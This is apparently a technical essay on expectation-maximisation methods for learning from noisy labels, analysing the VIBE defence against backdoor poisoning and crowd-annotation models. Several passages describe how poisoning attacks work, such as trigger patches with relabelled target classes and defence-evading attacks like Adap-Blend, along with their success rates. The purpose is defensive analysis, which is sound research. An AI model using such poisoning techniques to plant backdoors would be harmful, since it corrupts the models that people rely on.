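EM takes several rounds to reach this answer. If $p$ starts at 0.6, the first E-step gives cat a posterior of 0.86 on the photographs labelled "cat" and 0.27 on the others. The new $p$ is the average over the cluster, 0.74. The next round raises it to 0.82, past the threshold, so from the third E-step onwards the posterior favours cat on all 100 photographs. Progress then slows, and $p$ is only about 0.95 after ten rounds.

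Cluster size matters too. The posterior favours "cat" for this cluster's "dog"-labelled examples only if $p$ is above 0.8, which requires more than 68% of the cluster's labels to be "cat". A cluster of a hundred cats, each with an 80% chance of a correct label, will almost always meet that threshold, but a cluster of five will miss it about a quarter of the time, when three or fewer of its labels are correct. The estimate of $p$ also depends on the assumed noise rates. If we assumed that every label was correct, $p = 0.8$ would explain the same 80–20 split equally well, and choosing between the two explanations requires further conditions on $T$.

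No two real photographs are identical, so a network combines evidence from different images through its shared parameters. The classifier of Sabolić and colleagues turns an image into a unit vector $v$ and keeps one unit vector $\mu_l$ for each class. The probability of a class is proportional to its estimated overall frequency times $\exp(\kappa\, v\cdot\mu_l)$, with $\kappa = 10$ for CIFAR-10. Images whose vectors point in similar directions therefore get similar probabilities, and a correct label that moves $\mu_{\text{cat}}$ changes the prediction for every cat. If cats and dogs are equally common, the odds of cat over dog are 4 to 1 when the image's dot product with the cat vector exceeds its dot product with the dog vector by about 0.14.

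Feng and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this account. When they trained only a linear classifier on features from a pretrained network, correcting for the noise clearly improved accuracy, especially at high noise rates. A linear classifier has too few parameters to fit each image individually, but a full network trained for long enough can do so and lose the benefit of the correction.

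Pooling can also lead the method to the wrong label. If the network groups images by the attacker's yellow square instead of by the animal, the cluster with the square consists of dogs that are all labelled "cat". The calculation above, with 100 "cat" labels out of 100, again gives $p(\text{cat}) = 1$. Neighbours help only if most of them have correct labels, so the result depends heavily on which images the network treats as similar. This is one reason to learn features without labels first, because the network then can't learn from the labels that the square distinguishes cats from dogs. The features may still encode the square as a visible pattern.

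### The gradient of forward correction

*Forward correction* reaches the same training signal without an E-step. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, pass the classifier's output through $T$ and score the result against the observed label. With cross-entropy, the loss for one example is

$$L = -\ln \sum_{l} T[l,y]\,p(l|x).$$

Let $z_k$ be the classifier's score for class $k$ before the softmax. The derivative of a softmax probability $p(l|x)$ with respect to $z_k$ is $p(l|x)\,(\mathbf{1}[l=k] - p(k|x))$, where the bracketed indicator is 1 if $l = k$ and 0 otherwise. The chain rule then gives

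$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = -\frac{\sum_l T[l,y]\,p(l|x)\,(\mathbf{1}[l=k] - p(k|x))}{\sum_j T[j,y]\,p(j|x)} = p(k|x) - \frac{T[k,y]\,p(k|x)}{\sum_j T[j,y]\,p(j|x)}.$$

The last fraction is the E-step formula, so

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p(k|x) - q(k|x,y).$$

This matches the M-step gradient with a freshly computed $q$, as any gradient step on the likelihood does. Feng and colleagues state the identity for noise that may vary with the input. In *Learning from Noisy Labels with Noise Modeling Network*, Jiang, Silovsky and colleagues (2020) prove it for image tagging, where each tag is a separate yes-or-no question. They compare the noise model to a teacher that supplies soft targets to a student, the classifier.

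For the photograph with the label "dog", the gradients on the score for "cat" are:

| Classifier's $p$(cat) | Posterior $q$(cat) | Ordinary gradient | Corrected gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.03 |

A positive gradient means training lowers the score. In ordinary training, the gradient from a "dog" label grows as the classifier becomes more confident in "cat". With the correction, the gradient peaks at one third, when $p$ is two thirds, then shrinks towards zero as $p$ rises further.

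It never changes sign, though. Even a label that the classifier has overruled still pulls the prediction towards "dog", because the likelihood ratio favours "dog" on every image with that label. The correct labels in the same cluster outweigh this pull. At $p = 0.9$, each photograph labelled "cat" contributes a gradient of $-0.073$, and there are four for every one labelled "dog". The four together give $-0.29$ against $+0.21$ from the "dog" label, so $p$ keeps rising. In ordinary training the same five labels give $-0.4$ against $+0.9$, and $p$ falls back towards 0.8.

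Patrini and colleagues prove that, if $T$ is known and invertible, the classifier that minimises the corrected loss over the noisy distribution also minimises the ordinary loss over the clean one. This result applies to the whole distribution and isn't guaranteed for a finite training set. They also define a *backward* correction, which multiplies the vector of losses by the inverse of $T$ and can't be interpreted in the same way using a posterior. In the cat-and-dog example, it weights the recorded class by 1.33 and the other class by $-0.33$, neither of which can be a probability. A photograph correctly recorded as a cat, with $p(\text{cat}) = 0.9$, then has a negative loss of about $-0.63$.

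Unlike forward correction, a noise layer learns $T$ along with the classifier, but the gradient on the classifier's scores is the same either way. *Training Convolutional Networks* (2014) added such a layer to an image classifier and learned its parameters during training. According to *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024), the method penalised the trace of $T$ (the sum of its diagonal entries) to keep the matrix from getting too close to the identity. Patrini and colleagues considered joint training troublesome, and instead estimated $T$ first and then held it fixed. Goldberger and Ben-Reuven first trained the network without the layer, then used its confusion matrix to initialise the layer before training both.

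### What holding the targets fixed changes

Given this identity, some of the arguments for one method over the other don't hold up. Sabolić and colleagues introduce the lower bound after correctly observing that direct maximisation of the likelihood does not guarantee recovery of the clean classes, but EM with an exact posterior maximises the same likelihood and has no such guarantee either. Any gain their defence makes over a noise layer must come from something else, such as its pretrained features or the constraint it puts on $q$. Jiang and colleagues criticise EM for easily getting stuck in local optima, but their own network has the same likelihood and therefore the same local optima. Its advantage is that it doesn't have to be retrained in every round.

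If $q(\text{cat})$ is frozen at 0.69 for our photograph, repeated steps on that image alone lower the classifier's prediction for cat to 0.69, where it stays. If every step recomputes $q$, the target falls along with the prediction, which continues towards zero. Freezing limits how often a label can count against the classifier between refreshes, but two complete refits still lower the prediction from 0.9 to 0.36. Sabolić and colleagues refresh $q$ about thirty times, so freezing alone could hardly protect an image that the network could fit in isolation.

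The refresh schedule is therefore a choice between stale targets and targets that follow the network's latest mistakes. Early in training, when the classifier changes quickly, a long interval means it trains on targets from an outdated version of itself. Later, a short interval can reinforce an error almost as soon as it appears. When $q$ is computed separately, the code also has to treat it as a constant when differentiating the soft-target loss. If gradients flow through $q$ as well, the objective changes and the identity with forward correction no longer holds.

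Storing the posteriors also lets the E-step adjust them together, for instance so that their totals match expected class proportions, which a per-example loss does not allow. The posterior for one photograph then depends on the others directly as well as through shared parameters, and the odds formula alone no longer gives the final target.

### How much should the noise model see?

Everything so far works with either kind of noise model. The simpler kind, $p(y|l)$, is a transition matrix with 90 free parameters for ten classes. It gives all images with the same observed label the same likelihood ratios, so the threshold for overruling the label "dog" is the same for a sharp photograph and a blurred one.

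For a backdoor, the averaged matrix gives the observed label too much weight on images with the trigger and too little on images without it. In the attack that puts a yellow square on a tenth of the dogs and labels them "cat", the averaged matrix has $T[\text{dog},\text{cat}] = 0.1$ and $T[\text{cat},\text{cat}] = 1$. The label therefore favours "cat" by ten to one, and the classifier must give "dog" a probability above 0.91 to outweigh it. On an image with the square, the right ratio is one, because the attacker's label appears whatever the animal is, and any probability above one half should be enough. On an image without the square, the label is certainly correct, but a classifier that mistakes a cat for a dog with 95% confidence would still outweigh it under the averaged matrix.

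A model of the form $p(y|l,x)$ can learn different ratios for the two groups. There are several ways to build one:

- Jiang and colleagues compute the noise table for each tag from image features, using a linear function followed by a softmax. Removing the features turns it back into a fixed table.
- *Bridging Generative and Discriminative Noisy-Label Learning via Direction-Agnostic EM Formulation* (2023) uses a neural network that takes the image and a distribution over clean classes, and returns a distribution over recorded labels.
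- Sabolić and colleagues add the image's vector to the vector of the clean class, and compare the sum with a learned vector for each recorded label.

In the last of these, the score of a recorded label has one part that depends on the clean class and another that depends on the image. If a trigger raises the image part enough for the attacker's label, that label becomes nearly certain whatever the clean class, and the likelihood ratio correctly approaches one.

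The same freedom can leave the classifier with nothing to do. Suppose the noise model ignores the clean class and predicts the recorded label from the image alone, so that $p(y|l,x) = r(y|x)$ for every $l$. Then

$$\sum_l p(y|l,x)\,p(l|x) = r(y|x)\sum_l p(l|x) = r(y|x),$$

and the classifier has dropped out of the likelihood. A large enough network can make $r$ equal to one for every label in the training set, right or wrong, which is the best possible fit. Every likelihood ratio is then one, so $q(l|x,y) = p(l|x)$ and the gradient $p - q$ is zero. The classifier stays wherever it was when this happened. If that was a random initialisation, it will have learned nothing, despite a perfect score on the observed labels.

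A fixed table cannot ignore the clean class and still fit the data well, because it would then predict the same mixture of labels for every image, when most cats have the label "cat" and most trucks the label "truck". Only the classifier, $p(l|x)$, can account for how the labels vary from one image to the next, so it has to learn that variation. This constraint helps a lot, even when the table is wrong about individual images. Chen and colleagues still describe their fixed table as unidentifiable. For noise that depends on the input, Feng and colleagues call the problem "generally ill-posed without strong inductive biases", that is, without built-in assumptions about which explanations to prefer.

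Direct comparisons of the fixed table and the image-dependent noise model are mixed. Jiang and colleagues trained image taggers on words from five captions per picture, and randomly replaced some captions with ones from other pictures. With four of the five replaced, mean average precision (a score for ranking the right images first for each word) was 21.0% with no noise model, 19.4% with the fixed table and 22.4% with the image-dependent model. Looking at the image probably helped because the chance of losing a tag depends on the picture, even when captions are replaced at random. An object prominent enough to appear in all five captions always keeps its tag, while one mentioned in only one caption usually loses it. On individual video frames, the fixed table did slightly better, 34.8% against 34.5%.

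In Sabolić and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate over eight attacks was 3.2% with the image-dependent model and 6.8% with the fixed table. Nearly all of the difference comes from Adap-Blend, an attack designed to evade defences, which succeeded 9.0% of the time against the image-dependent model and 36.7% against the fixed table. Without it, the averages would be 2.4% and 2.6%. On the related Adap-Patch attack, the fixed table was much better, at 1.1% against 8.6%. The fixed table was also slightly better on average with frozen features from a large pretrained model.

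The choice between a fixed table and an image-dependent noise model seems to depend on how good the features are at the start. If they already place a dog with a yellow square among the other dogs, the classifier can reach the high odds that a fixed table requires, and a more flexible noise model mostly adds ways for training to fail. If the features are weaker, the classifier may never reach 0.91 on such an image, and lowering the threshold where the trigger appears can be enough to recover the clean label. The fixed table is also easier to inspect. After an attack that relabelled a tenth of every class as another class, the table that Sabolić and colleagues' model learned matched the true rates to one decimal place in eight of its ten rows. Getting such a table from the image-dependent model requires averaging its predictions over the images.

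## What does the entropy term do, and why constrain the class proportions?

The exact E-step gives entropy a weight of one and treats every example separately. In VIBE, Sabolić and colleagues cut the entropy weight to 1/25 and require the posteriors across examples to add up to a set number for each class.

### Changing the weight on entropy

Write $a_l = p(y|l,x)\,p(l|x)$ for the joint term of class $l$, and give the entropy a weight of $1/\lambda$. For one example, the E-step then maximises

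$$\sum_l q(l)\ln a_l + \frac{1}{\lambda}H(q).$$

Without the entropy term, the objective is a weighted average of the $K$ numbers $\ln a_l$. A weighted average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so the best $q$ puts all its weight on the class with the largest joint term.

With a positive entropy weight, add a Lagrange multiplier $\mu$ for the condition that $q$ sums to one, and set the derivative for each class to zero:

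$$\ln a_l - \frac{1}{\lambda}\big(\ln q(l) + 1\big) - \mu = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q(l) = \frac{a_l^{\lambda}}{\sum_k a_k^{\lambda}}.$$

This is the *tempered posterior*, which is the exact Bayes posterior at $\lambda = 1$. Substituting it into the objective gives a maximum of $\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\sum_l a_l^{\lambda}$, which equals the log-likelihood at $\lambda = 1$ and approaches the logarithm of the largest joint term as $\lambda$ grows.

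Take the photograph labelled "cat" whose joint terms were 0.18 for cat and 0.08 for dog. Their ratio is 2.25, and tempering raises it to the power $\lambda$:

| $\lambda$ | $q$(cat) | Tempered objective | Ordinary ELBO at the same $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60 | −0.693 | −1.366 |
| 1 | 0.69 | −1.347 | −1.347 |
| 2 | 0.84 | −1.625 | −1.401 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −1.715 | −1.715 |

The log-likelihood is −1.347. For $\lambda$ above one, the tempered objective is still a lower bound on it, but a looser one. For $\lambda$ below one, the objective can exceed the log-likelihood, as in the first row, so it isn't a bound.

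While the classifier and noise model stay fixed, tempering never changes which class is most probable, only how much weight the other classes get. *Information Gap and Feasibility-Aware Inference in Binomial Logistic Mixtures* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a much simpler model, where an entropy term closely related to tempering improved the calibration of the soft posteriors but left the hard group assignments essentially unchanged. In that work, however, the term shrinks as the dataset grows. A network that trains on $q$ for thousands of steps has more opportunity to reach different class assignments.

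### Annealing goes the other way

The best-known use of tempering makes $q$ softer than the posterior. Ueda and Nakano, in *Deterministic Annealing Variant of the EM Algorithm*, wanted EM to depend less on its starting point, because the first posteriors come from poor parameters and relying on them can leave EM stuck at a poor solution. They started with a power close to zero, which makes $q$ almost uniform, ran EM to convergence, increased the power slightly, and repeated until the power reached one.

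They tried this on 100 numbers drawn from two bell curves, a small one centred at −2 and a larger one at 2. From two bad starting points, ordinary EM swapped the curves, putting the small one at about 2.0 and the larger one at about −1.7. The annealed version reached −2.02 and 1.88 from both, but took 43 iterations, compared with 12 and 19 for ordinary EM.

Choi and Oh (2026), in *Dual-Homotopy Framework for Constrained EM Algorithm*, attribute the benefit to weaker dependence on the previous parameters. The M-step fits targets that the previous parameters produced, so it partly refits those parameters, and a more diffuse $q$ reduces this effect. They prove only that an upper bound on the effect shrinks as the power decreases, for powers up to one half.

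VIBE's $\lambda$ of 25 therefore makes $q$ sharper, the opposite of annealing. Samdani, Chang and Roth (2012), in *Unified Expectation Maximization*, describe both effects with a single weight on the entropy term. A weight of zero gives *hard EM*, which assigns each example to a single class. A weight of one gives standard EM, and annealing lowers the weight from a very large value to one. VIBE's weight is 1/25, or 0.04, which is close to hard EM.

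Samdani and colleagues tested weights between zero and one on language tasks such as tagging parts of speech and aligning words across two languages. An intermediate weight often did best. Part of their explanation is that a sentence has a huge number of possible taggings, and standard EM can spread a lot of probability over implausible ones. That matters much less with ten image classes. They also cite a parsing result in which standard EM, starting from good parameters, drifted much further from them than hard EM did and lost accuracy. This seems closer to VIBE's situation, because VIBE's pretrained features also give it a good start.

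### What sharp targets do to the classifier

Hard and standard EM can share the same M-step, as *The Fenchel-Young Generalization of Bayesian Principles* (2025) shows for Gaussian mixtures, so that only the targets differ. But for a classifier, this difference can reverse the direction of training.

The classifier gives the earlier photograph labelled "dog" a "cat" probability of 0.9. With the exact posterior, the gradient on the "cat" score is 0.21, so training still lowers the score a little. With $\lambda = 25$, the target for "cat" is almost 1, so the gradient is about $0.9 - 1 = -0.1$ and training raises the score.

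The label favours dog by four to one, so if the classifier's odds for cat are $o$, the tempered odds are $(o/4)^\lambda$. They exceed $o$, and so reverse the gradient, when

$$o > 4^{\lambda/(\lambda-1)}.$$

At $\lambda = 2$ the classifier needs odds above 16 to 1 for this. At $\lambda = 25$ it needs only 4.24 to 1, just above the 4 to 1 at which it overrules the label, so nearly every example whose label it overrules then trains it towards its own answer. This removes the remaining influence of a wrong label, but reinforces the classifier's mistake if the classifier was wrong.

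Below the threshold, the correction disappears. If the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.7, the exact posterior is 0.37 and the gradient is 0.33. With $\lambda = 25$, the target for cat is practically zero and the gradient is 0.7, the same as in ordinary training on the label "dog". So a sharp E-step either keeps a label or replaces it completely, which is close to the yes-or-no decision that treating the class as hidden was supposed to avoid. The decision isn't final, since VIBE recomputes $q$ every 1,000 steps. Chen and colleagues keep the untempered posterior because, they argue, methods that settle on a single corrected label accumulate errors during training.

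### Three entropies that are easy to confuse

Papers in this area reward entropy in one place and penalise it in another, sometimes within the same method. Whether that makes sense depends on which distribution the entropy belongs to. Here are three ways to assign a set of images to two classes:

| Assignment | Average entropy per image | Entropy of the class totals |
|---|---|---|
| Every image half cat, half dog | 0.693 | 0.693 |
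| Every image certainly cat | 0 | 0 |
| Half the images certainly cat, half certainly dog | 0 | 0.693 |

The entropy in the ELBO is the per-image one, and the bound rewards it. On its own it would favour the first row.

*Entropy minimisation* penalises the per-image entropy, usually that of the classifier's predictions, to make those predictions confident. The penalty doesn't distinguish the second row from the third, and assigning every image to the same class with full confidence minimises it.

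Maximising the entropy of the class totals prevents that collapse. Asano, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2019), in *Self-labelling via simultaneous clustering and representation learning*, had no labels at all, so their network could have driven the cross-entropy to zero by giving every image the same label. They prevented this by requiring classes of equal size. They also showed that this fits the single goal of maximising the mutual information between image and label, which is the entropy of the totals minus the average entropy per image. Only the third row scores well on this measure. *Rethinking Semi-Supervised Node Classification with Self-Supervised Graph Clustering* (2025) likewise describes a constraint that keeps the totals balanced while training makes the individual predictions more confident.

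VIBE involves all three. Giving $H(q)$ a weight of 1/25 is equivalent to subtracting $0.96\,H(q)$ from the full ELBO, so a penalty on per-image entropy cancels most of the bound's reward for it. The fixed class totals then balance the classes. Chen and colleagues leave the posterior unchanged and balance the class sizes with a separate loss.

The classifier can collapse even when labels are observed, because an image-dependent noise model can explain those labels on its own. Fixing the class totals prevents the classifier from labelling every image a truck, which it could otherwise do without lowering the likelihood.

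### Fixing the class totals

Gunawardana and Byrne showed that restricting $q$ usually moves EM away from the stationary points of the likelihood. A restriction on class totals can be less harmful than most, because the correct posteriors nearly satisfy it when the dataset is large and the model and assumed frequencies are right. By the law of total probability, the average of $p(l|x,y)$ over the whole population equals the overall frequency of class $l$.

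Mena, Nejatbakhsh and colleagues (2020) use this in *Sinkhorn EM* for mixture models whose class frequencies are known. Their E-step maximises the usual bound over only those $q$ whose class totals match the known frequencies, so the result is still a lower bound on the log-likelihood. With unlimited data from the assumed model, this bound also has its maximum at the true parameters. For a mixture of two bell curves with opposite means, they found that the constrained version avoids wrong solutions over a wider range of class frequencies than standard EM. This is good evidence for the constraint in that one-parameter model, but only suggestive for a deep network.

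For $N$ examples, let $Q_{il} = q_i(l)/N$, and let $\pi_l$ be the assumed frequency of class $l$. The constrained E-step is

$$\max_{Q\ge 0}\; \sum_{i,l} Q_{il}\ln a_{il} + \frac{1}{\lambda}H(Q) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_l Q_{il} = \frac{1}{N}, \quad \sum_i Q_{il} = \pi_l.$$

This is an *entropy-regularised optimal transport* problem. Optimal transport finds the cheapest way to move goods from suppliers to depots. Here each example supplies $1/N$ of the probability, class $l$ must receive exactly $\pi_l$, and the transport cost per unit from example $i$ to class $l$ is $-\ln a_{il}$, which is lower when the class explains the example better.

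Without the entropy term this is a linear program. Asano and colleagues point out that with equal class sizes its solution gives each example one whole class, but that standard solvers are too slow for millions of images. The entropy term makes a much faster method possible. Give each row constraint a multiplier $\alpha_i$ and each column constraint a multiplier $\beta_l$. Setting the derivative for one entry to zero, and absorbing constants into the multipliers, gives

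$$\ln a_{il} - \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln Q_{il} - \alpha_i - \beta_l = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad Q_{il} = u_i\, a_{il}^{\lambda}\, v_l,$$

with $u_i = e^{-\lambda\alpha_i}$ and $v_l = e^{-\lambda\beta_l}$. So the solution is the table of tempered joint terms with each row and each column multiplied by some positive number. The *Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm* finds those numbers by correcting the rows and the columns in turn:

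$$u_i \leftarrow \frac{1/N}{\sum_l a_{il}^{\lambda}v_l}, \qquad v_l \leftarrow \frac{\pi_l}{\sum_i a_{il}^{\lambda}u_i}.$$

The column factor $v_l$ is the same for every example, so the constraint multiplies the tempered odds of cat against dog by $v_{\text{cat}}/v_{\text{dog}}$ on every image. Mena and colleagues therefore describe their constrained $q$ as an ordinary posterior under a "tilted prior".

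### One round on four photographs

Suppose four photographs should contain two cats and two dogs, but three are labelled "cat", and annotators are right 90% of the time. With $\lambda = 1$ and both column factors starting at one, the first row correction returns the ordinary posteriors.

| Label | Joint terms (cat, dog) | Ordinary $q$(cat) | After one round | At convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
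| cat | 0.81, 0.01 | 0.988 | 0.976 | 0.920 |
| cat | 0.72, 0.02 | 0.973 | 0.947 | 0.836 |
| cat | 0.18, 0.08 | 0.692 | 0.530 | 0.242 |
| dog | 0.01, 0.81 | 0.012 | 0.006 | 0.002 |
| Total | | 2.67 | 2.46 | 2.00 |

The posteriors add up to 2.67 cats and 1.33 dogs. The column correction multiplies the cat column by $2/2.67 = 0.75$ and the dog column by $2/1.33 = 1.50$. The third photograph now has 0.52 for cat and 0.46 for dog, which add up to 0.98, so the row correction rescales them to 0.53 and 0.47. The cat total has dropped to 2.46. Further rounds bring it to 2, and the odds for cat on every photograph fall to about a seventh of their original value.

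The third photograph changes class because it was closest to the boundary, but the second also loses about 0.14 of its "cat" probability. With $\lambda = 25$, the first two photographs stay in the "cat" class and the third moves to "dog", all with near certainty. When $\lambda$ is large, the constraint moves whole examples from one class to the other, starting with those closest to the boundary.

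If the four images really contain three cats, the constraint has created an error. This could easily be the case, because small groups seldom match the overall class frequencies. A random minibatch of 256 images from ten equal classes has about 26 of each, give or take five, so forcing exact equality within a minibatch would mislabel some images every time. Sabolić and colleagues instead apply the constraint across a large part of the dataset at once. On ImageNet, with 1.2 million images and 1,000 classes, this takes 36.5 seconds and uses 10.5 GB of GPU memory each time, and they do it only 30 times during training.

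A large $\lambda$ can also cause numerical underflow. For example, a joint term of 0.01 raised to the 25th power is $10^{-50}$, which rounds to zero in standard 32-bit floating point. Working with logarithms avoids this.

### Why balanced totals help against a single-target attack

In the usual backdoor benchmark, the attacker gives all poisoned images one target label. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class. In most of their tests, Sabolić and colleagues poison 10% of the training set, or 5,000 images, and use class zero (airplanes) as the target. If the attacker picks those images only from the other nine classes, 10,000 images end up labelled "airplane". If the attacker picks from all ten classes, about 500 of them are already airplanes, so the total is about 9,500.

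A uniform $\pi$ limits the airplane class to 5,000 images, so at least 4,500 of the images labelled "airplane" have to move to other classes, however high a probability the noise model assigns to the labels being correct. The other nine classes have room for these images because they are 4,500 short in total.

The constraint sets how many images must leave the airplane class, and the joint terms determine which ones. If the classifier recognises objects, the joint terms penalise moving a truck with the trigger much less than moving a real airplane. If the classifier has already learned the trigger, the poisoned images look like the most typical airplanes and the constraint pushes out unusual real ones instead, so it can't replace good features.

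It also depends on the attack changing the totals. At a poisoning rate of 1%, only 450 to 500 extra images carry the target label, so the constraint has much less to correct. VIBE's main version had its two highest attack success rates on CIFAR-10 against attacks at that rate, though both attacks were also designed to evade defences. An attack that moves a tenth of every class to the next class leaves each class with 5,000 labels, so the observed labels already satisfy the constraint. VIBE still held that attack's success rate to about 1%, so balancing the totals can't fully explain its results. Symmetric label noise on balanced data also leaves the totals balanced.

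### When the proportions are wrong

Suppose a set of 1,000 medical scans has 950 from healthy patients and 50 from patients with a disease. A uniform $\pi$ requires 500 in each class, so the E-step has to move probability equivalent to at least 450 healthy scans into the disease class. At least nine tenths of the disease labels the classifier trains on would then be wrong, and a large $\lambda$ would make those wrong labels confident.

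Asano and colleagues tested their method on uneven data by removing half the trucks from CIFAR-10 and, in a harsher test, 10% of one class, 20% of the next, and so on. The accuracy of a linear classifier on their features fell only from 79.8% with the full data to 79.5% without half the trucks and 77.2% in the harsher test. Training with true labels lost slightly more, going from 90.2% to 86.8%. But they sorted the images into 128 equal clusters that didn't have to match the ten classes, so a rare class could fill fewer clusters. That isn't possible in a noisy-label method with one column per class, so their result is little evidence of how such a method would handle uneven data. Chen and colleagues state that they studied only balanced datasets.

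Setting $\pi$ to the observed label frequencies would defeat the purpose under attack, because the attacker has changed them. If the noise is class-conditional and $T$ is known and invertible, one can solve for $\pi$ from $P(y) = \sum_l \pi_l\,T[l,y]$. The constraint can also be softer. *Alternating Projections for Learning with Expectation Constraints* (2012) describes penalties that pull the totals towards a target without requiring an exact match. The E-step of Samdani and colleagues allows upper limits, so someone who knows only that no class exceeds 15% of the data could impose only that limit.

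VIBE nominally learns $\pi$, but it multiplies the trainable numbers by $c = 0.02$ before applying a softmax, so $\pi$ can change very little. The gradient on each number can't exceed 0.02, and training takes 30,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.001. If the loss is averaged over the minibatch and the optimiser has no momentum, each number can move by at most 0.6 over training, which changes the relative weight of a class by about 1.2%. Momentum could make that perhaps ten times larger. A $\pi$ that starts uniform would therefore stay nearly uniform, which suits CIFAR-10 but wouldn't adapt to the class proportions in the medical scans. Sabolić and colleagues found that varying $c$ from 0.01 to 0.05 had almost no effect, but they tested this on balanced data, where $\pi$ should be uniform anyway.

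### Is $\lambda = 25$ a good choice?

Sabolić and colleagues settled on $\lambda = 25$ in early experiments. They correctly note that for any $\lambda$ above one, $H(Q)/\lambda$ is smaller than $H(Q)$, so the objective remains a lower bound, though $\lambda = 1$ gives the tightest one. With $\lambda = 25$ and $\pi$ fixed, exact E- and M-steps would still both increase the same function, but that function is no longer the log-likelihood of the observed labels, and the $q$ from the E-step is no longer the Bayes posterior.

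Their formula for the bound also appears to contain a slip. They define $H(Q) = -\sum_{i,l} Q_{il}(\ln Q_{il} - 1)$, which is the usual entropy plus one, because the entries of $Q$ add up to one. Substituting $q_i(l) = N Q_{il}$ into the ELBO then gives

$$\frac{1}{N}\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i,l} Q_{il}\ln a_{il} + H(Q) - 1 - \ln N,$$

whereas the paper has $+1 - \ln N$. A dataset with one example and one class is enough to check. There $Q = 1$ and $H(Q) = 1$, and the ELBO should equal $\ln a$. The corrected formula gives $\ln a$, and the published one gives $\ln a + 2$, which is above the log-likelihood. The constant contains neither $Q$ nor $\theta$, so the error changes neither the E-step nor training.

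Setting $\lambda = 25$ leaves very few soft labels. When the largest joint term is 1.2 times the next one, its class gets about 99% of the weight those two share. In VIBE's classifier, a difference of 0.01 between an image's similarities to two class vectors gives odds of about 1.1 to 1, which become 12 to 1 when raised to the 25th power.

The sensitivity test compared $\lambda$ at 10, 25 and 50 on CIFAR-10 with the BadNets attack. Clean accuracy was 94.4%, 94.4% and 94.5%, and the attack success rate was 0.5%, 0.4% and 0.5%. All three values make the E-step nearly hard. Even at $\lambda = 10$, if one joint term is 1.6 times the next, it gets 99% of their shared weight, so the three settings differ only on images that are close to a tie. Without a run at $\lambda = 1$, we can't tell whether sharpening the posterior helps, and any difference would be hard to detect when the attack already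 succeeds less than 1% of the time. Running $\lambda = 1$ against Adap-Blend, with and without the fixed totals, would separate the effect of sharpening from that of the constraint.

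## How well does the method work on noisy labels?

Researchers have tested the method on annotators' mistakes for much longer than on attacks. The results depend heavily on what evidence the method has about the true class besides the recorded label. In the earliest version, that evidence came from other annotators.

### Several annotators per item

In the model of Dawid and Skene, every annotator has a separate transition matrix. Let $T_r$ be the matrix of annotator $r$, who gave the label $y_r$, and let $\pi_l$ be the overall frequency of category $l$. If annotators err independently given the true category, the E-step is

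$$q(l) \propto \pi_l \prod_r T_r[l,y_r],$$

and the M-step re-estimates each matrix from the expected counts. Dawid and Skene called EM a "slow but sure" way to fit the model. It remains a standard tool: Toloka's *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid_skene.DawidSkene*, part of a software library for combining crowd workers' answers, runs the same two steps.

*Learning From Crowds* (Raykar, Yu and colleagues, 2010) replaces the overall frequency $\pi_l$ with a classifier $p(l|x)$. The task is to predict whether a suspicious region on a medical scan is cancerous. Only a biopsy can confirm the answer, so the training labels come from several radiologists who often disagree. The model gives each radiologist two accuracy rates, one for cancerous regions and one for benign ones. The E-step multiplies the classifier's odds by one likelihood ratio per radiologist, and the M-step fits a logistic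 regression to the resulting soft labels.

Suppose an expert radiologist, who is right 95% of the time on both cancerous and benign regions, labels a region cancerous, while three novices, each right 60% of the time, label it benign. A majority vote would label it benign. But the expert's label favours cancer by 19 to 1, and each novice's label favours benign by only 1.5 to 1, so the four labels together give odds of $19/1.5^3 = 5.6$ to 1 for cancer. If the classifier's odds from the image are 10 to 1 against cancer, the posterior probability of cancer drops to 0.36.

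The algorithm doesn't need to be told which radiologist is the expert. It starts from the share of votes for each class, uses those shares to estimate each radiologist's accuracy, and then reweights the votes. This can go wrong when annotators make the same mistakes, because the algorithm treats their agreement as evidence of accuracy. Raykar and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption isn't true in general. For instance, almost every radiologist recognises an advanced cancer, so their labels are correlated even among cancerous regions.

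Raykar and colleagues also compared learning the classifier and the true labels together with learning them in two stages. Smyth had used the two-stage approach in earlier work on volcanoes in satellite images of Venus, first estimating the true labels without the image features and then training a classifier on the estimates. Learning both together gave a better classifier and better estimates of the true labels, so the classifier's evidence helped the E-step even when several labels were available.

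Later work in this line mostly makes the annotator model more realistic. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (2024) adds the difficulty of each item, since even a good annotator makes more mistakes on hard ones. It also ranks as worst the approach of choosing a single best label for each item, whether by majority vote or highest posterior probability, which supports training on soft labels.

### One label per item

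With a single radiologist, Raykar and colleagues' model becomes a two-class transition matrix. Work from the 2010s on this harder case is now mainly of historical interest, but it introduced most of the later design choices.

In *Learning to Label Aerial Images from Noisy Data*, Mnih and Hinton (2012) used existing maps as labels for aerial photographs. Maps leave out many buildings and small roads, and they sometimes draw objects slightly out of place. A transition matrix can describe the omissions as a probability that road is labelled "not road". It describes the shifts badly, because whether a pixel is mislabelled then depends on its neighbours. Mnih and Hinton designed two robust loss functions for these errors and reported large improvements on two aerial datasets. Their approach handles only two classes.

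Bekker and Goldberger (2016) treated the class as hidden in a multi-class network and trained it with full EM rounds, which required the repeated retraining described earlier. Goldberger and Ben-Reuven (2017) replaced the alternation with a softmax noise layer. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2018) returned to crowd workers, but with as few as one label per example. They estimated each worker's error rates by comparing that worker's labels with the classifier's predictions, whereas Dawid and Skene's model relies on other annotators' labels. They also argued that, if workers are good enough, a fixed budget is better spent on labelling more examples once than on labelling fewer examples repeatedly.

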